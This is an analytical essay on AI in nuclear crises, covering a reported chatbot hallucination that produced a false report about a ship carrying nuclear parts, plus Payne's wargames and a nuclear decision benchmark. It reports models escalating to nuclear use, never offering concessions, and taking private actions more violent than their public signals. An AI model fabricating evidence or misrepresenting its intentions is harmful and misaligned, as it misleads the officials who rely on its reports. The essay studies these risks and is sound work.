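The second use of AI may have done as much damage as the first. Chip.pl's *Fałszywy raport AI poruszył wojsko. To już nie jest zabawna halucynacja chatbota* (2026) calls the effect a laundering of authority. A person who reads a chatbot's answer on a screen knows to be careful with it, but an officer who receives a standard report expects that an analyst has weighed the evidence, even though the new format added none. NORAD's line-check message caused similar trouble in 1980 because it looked like an attack warning.

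Another reason to doubt the claim was that very few ships carry parts for nuclear weapons. If a chatbot flagged the one real case among 10,000 manifests but wrongly flagged 1 in 1,000 of the rest, 10 of its 11 alarms would be false.

Rare errors are also likely to turn up somewhere because so many people use these tools. In January 2026, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, launched a strategy to give AI tools to about three million military and civilian staff. The department later announced that more than 1.3 million people had used its GenAI.mil service, entering tens of millions of prompts in five months, according to TechRadar. The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* reports that, according to one of CNN's sources, similar hallucinations had appeared elsewhere in the intelligence agencies. Officials also said that analysts were under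 pressure to work faster and that rules for AI varied across the government.

### What is not known about the ship

The account relies entirely on unnamed sources. CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying or which chatbot the analyst had used, and the ship's name and the exact date are not public. Without knowing the cargo, outsiders cannot tell whether the chatbot invented the nuclear parts or misread a real item on the manifest. A misreading is quite possible, because many components of a nuclear programme also have civilian uses.

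The retellings also differ on how the classified material reached the chatbot. Ynetnews reports that the system drew on intercepts in government databases, whereas The Indian Express reports that the analyst supplied them. The mistake would have been easier to catch if the analyst had pasted in the intercepts and so had the evidence at hand. A tool that searched a database by itself might have used documents the analyst never opened.

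The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not answer CNN's questions. Without confirming or denying the story, a defence official later told The Daily Beast (*Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*) that the military does not comment on specific intelligence reports and that it remained committed to "rigorous verification of all intelligence inputs".

Three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, asked the inspectors general, the government's internal watchdogs, to investigate it (Gulf News, *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*). They also cited reports that an AI targeting system had used outdated geographical data in an American strike on Minab, in Iran. Their letter relied on press reports for both cases, and no findings seem to have appeared since.

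One source told CNN that the report "almost started a war", which is possible, but the evidence does not show it. According to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, a boarding would probably have caused a serious diplomatic incident. A war would have required several further decisions.

However, China would have been right to regard the boarding as deliberate. American officers would have ordered it because of a false belief, whereas the BrahMos launch was an accident. The United States would have had to persuade China that the officers had honestly believed the report, and the officers would not have known that AI was at fault until somebody re-examined the report.

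Chinese reaction in public was measured. Shen Yi of Fudan University said in *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*, an article in the state-run Global Times, that the two countries could work together to keep technical failures from turning into crises without sharing algorithms or military models. Five days after the article appeared, the White House announced its channel with China for AI incidents.

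### Payne's nuclear crisis game

The first such simulations used language models that are now several generations old. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues had models run invented countries and found that most of them escalated, sometimes suddenly, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. The same year, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a US–China wargame without nuclear options. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their choices shifted when the researchers changed the scenario.

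In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, tested newer models in longer games. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. One country had better technology but weaker conventional forces, and the other had a larger army and a leader who liked taking risks. The seven scenarios included a threatened alliance, a contest over resources, fear of a first strike and a government fighting for survival. Nine games were open-ended, with a limit of 40 turns, and 12 had a deadline written into the story.

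On every turn, each model wrote an assessment of the situation, forecast what the opponent would do, and then chose a public signal and a private action. The two did not have to match. Both sides moved at the same time.

The models chose their actions from a ladder of 30 options, which Payne adapted from the 44-rung ladder that the strategist Herman Kahn published in 1965. Payne scored the options from −95 for complete surrender, through 0 for a return to the starting position, to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war. The models received only descriptions in words, without the scores, and had to infer which options were more violent.

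Payne reports how often each model reached each of four levels. "Tactical" weapons are for use on or near a battlefield, while a "strategic" strike would hit the enemy's homeland. The percentages are consistent with 14 appearances per model, if a model's game against itself counts as two.

| Level reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling, such as alerts and posturing (125 or more) | 14 (100%) | 14 (100%) | 13 (93%) |
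| Use of tactical nuclear weapons (450 or more) | 12 (86%) | 11 (79%) | 9 (64%) |
| Threat of a strategic nuclear strike (850 or more) | 9 (64%) | 4 (29%) | 5 (36%) |
| All-out nuclear war (1,000) | 0 | 1 (7%) | 2 (14%) |

Both sides made nuclear signals in 20 of the 21 games, or 95 per cent. This is not the rate of nuclear use, because it includes alerts and posturing in which nobody fired a weapon. According to the table's totals, models reached the level for tactical nuclear use in 32 of 42 appearances, so at least one side reached it in at least 16 games. These counts may be slightly too high because the levels are cumulative. A model that jumped straight to threatening a strategic strike could count as having passed the tactical-use level (450) without firing anything.

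GPT-5.2 was much more violent in games with a deadline. In open-ended games, it crossed the tactical line in only 1 of 6 appearances and lost every game against other models. With a deadline, it crossed the line in all 8 appearances and won 6 of its 8 games against other models. Claude won all its open-ended games against other models but only a third of those with deadlines. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, so he could not fully separate the effects of the two.

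The models sometimes reduced the violence, but none chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, which ranged from a minimal one to surrender. The furthest any of them de-escalated was to return to the starting position, which they did in 6.9 per cent of their choices.

### Accidents that only one player knew about

Payne also built accidents into the game. With a small probability, the program replaced a model's chosen action with a more violent one, to represent a technical failure, a misunderstanding or an unauthorised act. The program reported the accident to the model whose action it had replaced, but showed the opponent only the action.

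Two of the three all-out nuclear wars happened because the program raised GPT-5.2's choice to 1,000, the score for all-out war. In a game about fear of a first strike, GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning, scored at 950. In a game about the survival of a government, it had chosen an expanded nuclear campaign, scored at 725. Gemini was the only model that deliberately chose all-out war, which it did by the fourth turn of another game.

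Three of the paper's footnotes describe all-out war as GPT-5.2's own choice, but the main text attributes both cases to the accident rule. The main text is more credible because it gives the action GPT-5.2 had originally chosen in each game. In the second case, GPT-5.2 also described its strikes as "strictly limited to military targets in the disputed theater", which fits its original, lower choice.

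That explanation was accurate about the plan but badly wrong about the risk. GPT-5.2 had already escalated so far that one accident could lead to all-out war. The same accident during a diplomatic protest would probably have done far less harm. Real forces on high alert create the same problem, because there are fewer steps between a mistake and a disaster.

Gemini was the opponent in both games. It had forecast that GPT-5.2 would make an all-out conventional effort in one and a nuclear threat in the other, partly because GPT-5.2 had often done less than it threatened. Both games ended on the turn of the accident, so they don't show whether Gemini would have recognised it as accidental.

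The other turns suggest that an accident would often have been hard to recognise. On average, the models' actions matched their signals about 70 per cent of the time, and Gemini's did so only half the time. Claude's actions matched its signals 84 per cent of the time at low levels of conflict, but at middle levels 70 per cent of its actions were more violent than it had announced.

As an illustration, suppose that 1 action in 20 is an accident that goes further than the player's signal. If the player also exceeds its signal on purpose in 5 per cent of its other actions, the chance that any such surprise is an accident is:

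0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05) ≈ 0.51

For a player that exceeds its signal on purpose 70 per cent of the time, the chance that any given excess was an accident falls to 0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.70), or about 7 per cent. A country that often goes further than it announces would therefore have trouble getting anyone to believe in a real accident. The 5 per cent accident rate is invented, but the argument holds for any low rate.

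### The same question, 380,000 times

Payne ran only 21 games, though they were long. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a large number of short questions. Researchers from CSIS and Scale AI, an American company that supplies data and tests for AI developers, released the benchmark in August 2026.

Two specialists in international security wrote 151 scenarios. In 76 of them, a nuclear-armed country had to decide how far to escalate. The others concerned arms control, stopping another country's nuclear programme, and whether to build nuclear weapons. They produced 9,514 prompts from these scenarios by changing which real country made the decision and adding sentences that raised the pressure. They gave each prompt five times to each of eight American and Chinese models, with the answer choices in random order, and collected 380,560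 responses.

In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear force. Jensen and colleagues' headline figure, the "nuclear-option rate", combines recommendations of nuclear threats and nuclear use. It ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. Almost all of these recommendations were for threats, which GLM recommended in 22 per cent of its answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9 per cent of its answers, but it was also the most likely to advise no escalation, in 58 per cent.

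The models differed from one another far more on escalation than on other subjects. Of the 28 pairs of models the team compared, 27 differed significantly on escalation, but none did on whether a country should build nuclear weapons. A model's answers to one kind of nuclear question are therefore of little use in predicting its answers to another.

Seven of the eight models also recommended nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. Jensen and colleagues do not claim that this is a mistake, since countries may have good reasons to act differently and the test has no correct answers. But the scenarios were otherwise identical, so the difference must come from what the models learned about North Korea in training. An analyst who used such a model to predict North Korean behaviour might mistake a common assumption in its training texts for independent evidence.

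Some of the pressure came from two sentences added to the prompt, one warning that the country's survival was at stake and the other raising a nuclear strike as a possible response. Three models chose nuclear options more often when the prompt included these sentences. The team always added both together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

All five answers to the same prompt agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts, and at least four agreed on 67 per cent. These figures imply that consistency was uneven, with some prompts or models producing nearly the same answer every time and others coming closer to a toss-up. If every model had given its usual answer 85 per cent of the time on every prompt, all five answers would have agreed on about 44 per cent of prompts (0.85^5), close to the real figure, but at least four would have agreed on 84 per cent. A person who asked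 only once could not tell how consistent the answer was.

The team used a setting that lets a model's answers vary. A lower setting would make the answers more repeatable, but it would hide the model's uncertainty without improving its advice.

The language of the question can also change the answer. Jensen and colleagues cite an August 2026 study by Touchent, which posed the same nuclear decision about invented countries in different languages. Some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. One possible reason is that so much Japanese writing about nuclear weapons deals with Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but the difference alone does not prove this. Whatever the reason, two allies with the same software could receive different advice because each used its own language.

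### Do the simulations show anything about a real crisis?

Payne's game may itself have pushed the models towards violence. It has a winner and a loser, which favours fighting on, and no real people die if the fighting continues. The models' training data also includes a great deal of fiction and strategic theory in which crises escalate. No leader has used nuclear weapons in war since the bombing of Japan in 1945, so the rate of nuclear use in the game is not a forecast of what real leaders would do.

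The benchmark offers a partial test of this objection because GPT-5.2 took part in both studies. It crossed the tactical line in 64 per cent of its appearances in Payne's games, but on the benchmark it recommended nuclear use in at most 1.9 per cent of its answers. Some of this gap comes from counting games in one study and single answers in the other. An average game lasted about 16 turns. If a player had a 1.9 per cent chance of using a nuclear weapon on each turn, the chance of at least one use in a game would be:

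1 − (1 − 0.019)^16 ≈ 0.26

The number of turns could therefore account for a rise from 2 to 26 per cent, but not to 64 per cent. The rest could come from the role of leader, the goal of winning, the deadlines, or the way one violent turn leads to another. A real crisis would include the last two, so the game is more relevant than the benchmark to how conflicts escalate, but its numbers are a poor guide to how often nuclear weapons would be used.

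Shrivastava and colleagues, as described by Jensen and colleagues, found that a model's decisions in a simulated military crisis could change when they reworded the question or merely asked it again. Critics can therefore argue that a simulation may reveal more about its wording than about the model. This is a good reason to distrust any single percentage, but it does not make the model more trustworthy, because a staff officer in a crisis would also have to choose some wording. If an officer who is already alarmed writes an alarming question, the answer may reflect the officer's own fear.

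The models in both studies have since been replaced by newer ones, which might behave better. The Maritime Executive expects the latest models to hallucinate less often, though it thinks they can still make mistakes. But there is some evidence that a company's newer models behave like its older ones. Payne had earlier helped to test an older generation in repeated games of cooperation and betrayal, covering nearly 32,000 decisions. Google's model was ruthless, OpenAI's was cooperative even when this made it lose, and Anthropic's was flexible. He found striking parallels in the nuclear games, at least when GPT-5.2 had no deadline. Even so, an armed force would still need to test the model it intends to use.

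Nobody has given a language model authority to launch nuclear weapons, and seven nuclear-armed states have promised that people will keep that authority. Payne's games, in which the model is the leader, should therefore not be read literally. Human control offers much less protection against harm from bad advice. In the ship case, the chatbot had no authority, and people made every decision that followed, from circulating the report to sending the aircraft.

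A more serious limitation is that the simulations mostly leave out the kind of error this history is about. They test how a model responds to a described crisis, but not whether it notices that a radar reading might be the moon or that a report might be false. Payne's accidents come closest, since a player has to interpret a violent act without knowing its cause. But none of the percentages in either study measures how likely a model is to believe a false warning.

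### What a model's advice could do to a decision

For a government in which humans make the final decision, the most useful result may be that the models in Payne's games did not offer concessions. Suppose an aide asks a model for three ways to respond to an enemy's threat and passes them to the president. If the model never proposes a concession, the president still makes the decision, but from a list that leaves out compromise. The Cuban Missile Crisis ended with concessions on both sides. The Soviet Union removed its missiles from Cuba, while the United States promised not to invade the island and privately agreed to withdraw its own missiles from Turkey. An adviser that behaved like those models would not have suggested the American concessions.

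Jensen and colleagues recommend checking whether a list of options leaves out answers a model would otherwise give. An aide could apply the same idea by asking the model directly for concessions and for the case against each option. The aide has to know what is missing, which is easier for a diplomat than for someone new to the subject.

A model's own warning that it may be misjudging the risks is not much protection. In one of Payne's games, Claude wrote that it "may be under-weighing the risks of continued escalation", then threatened a strategic nuclear strike on the same turn, with no visible sign that the admission had affected its choice.

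The models also seldom refused to answer. GLM had the most invalid responses on the benchmark, but it declined only five of some 47,000 prompts for safety or ethical reasons. A government therefore cannot rely on the models to refuse questions they should not answer. To keep chatbots away from nuclear options, it will have to set rules for staff and restrict staff access to the software.

A computer could ask a model the same question several times in seconds, which would show whether its advice is stable. If five answers split between restraint and a nuclear threat, an aide would know that the model offers no clear guidance. Five identical answers would be weaker evidence of good advice than they seem, because they all come from the same training and prompt. The analyst in the ship case, for example, could have asked the chatbot about the cargo five times and received the same wrong answer.

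Using models from different companies would help somewhat because their advice on escalation differs so much, though they may have learned from many of the same texts. For questions of fact, checking the original evidence is better. The officials who stopped the boarding had time to do this because a cargo ship moves slowly. A president with seven minutes to decide on a launch would not have time, so staff would have to check any AI-written claim before it entered the briefing.
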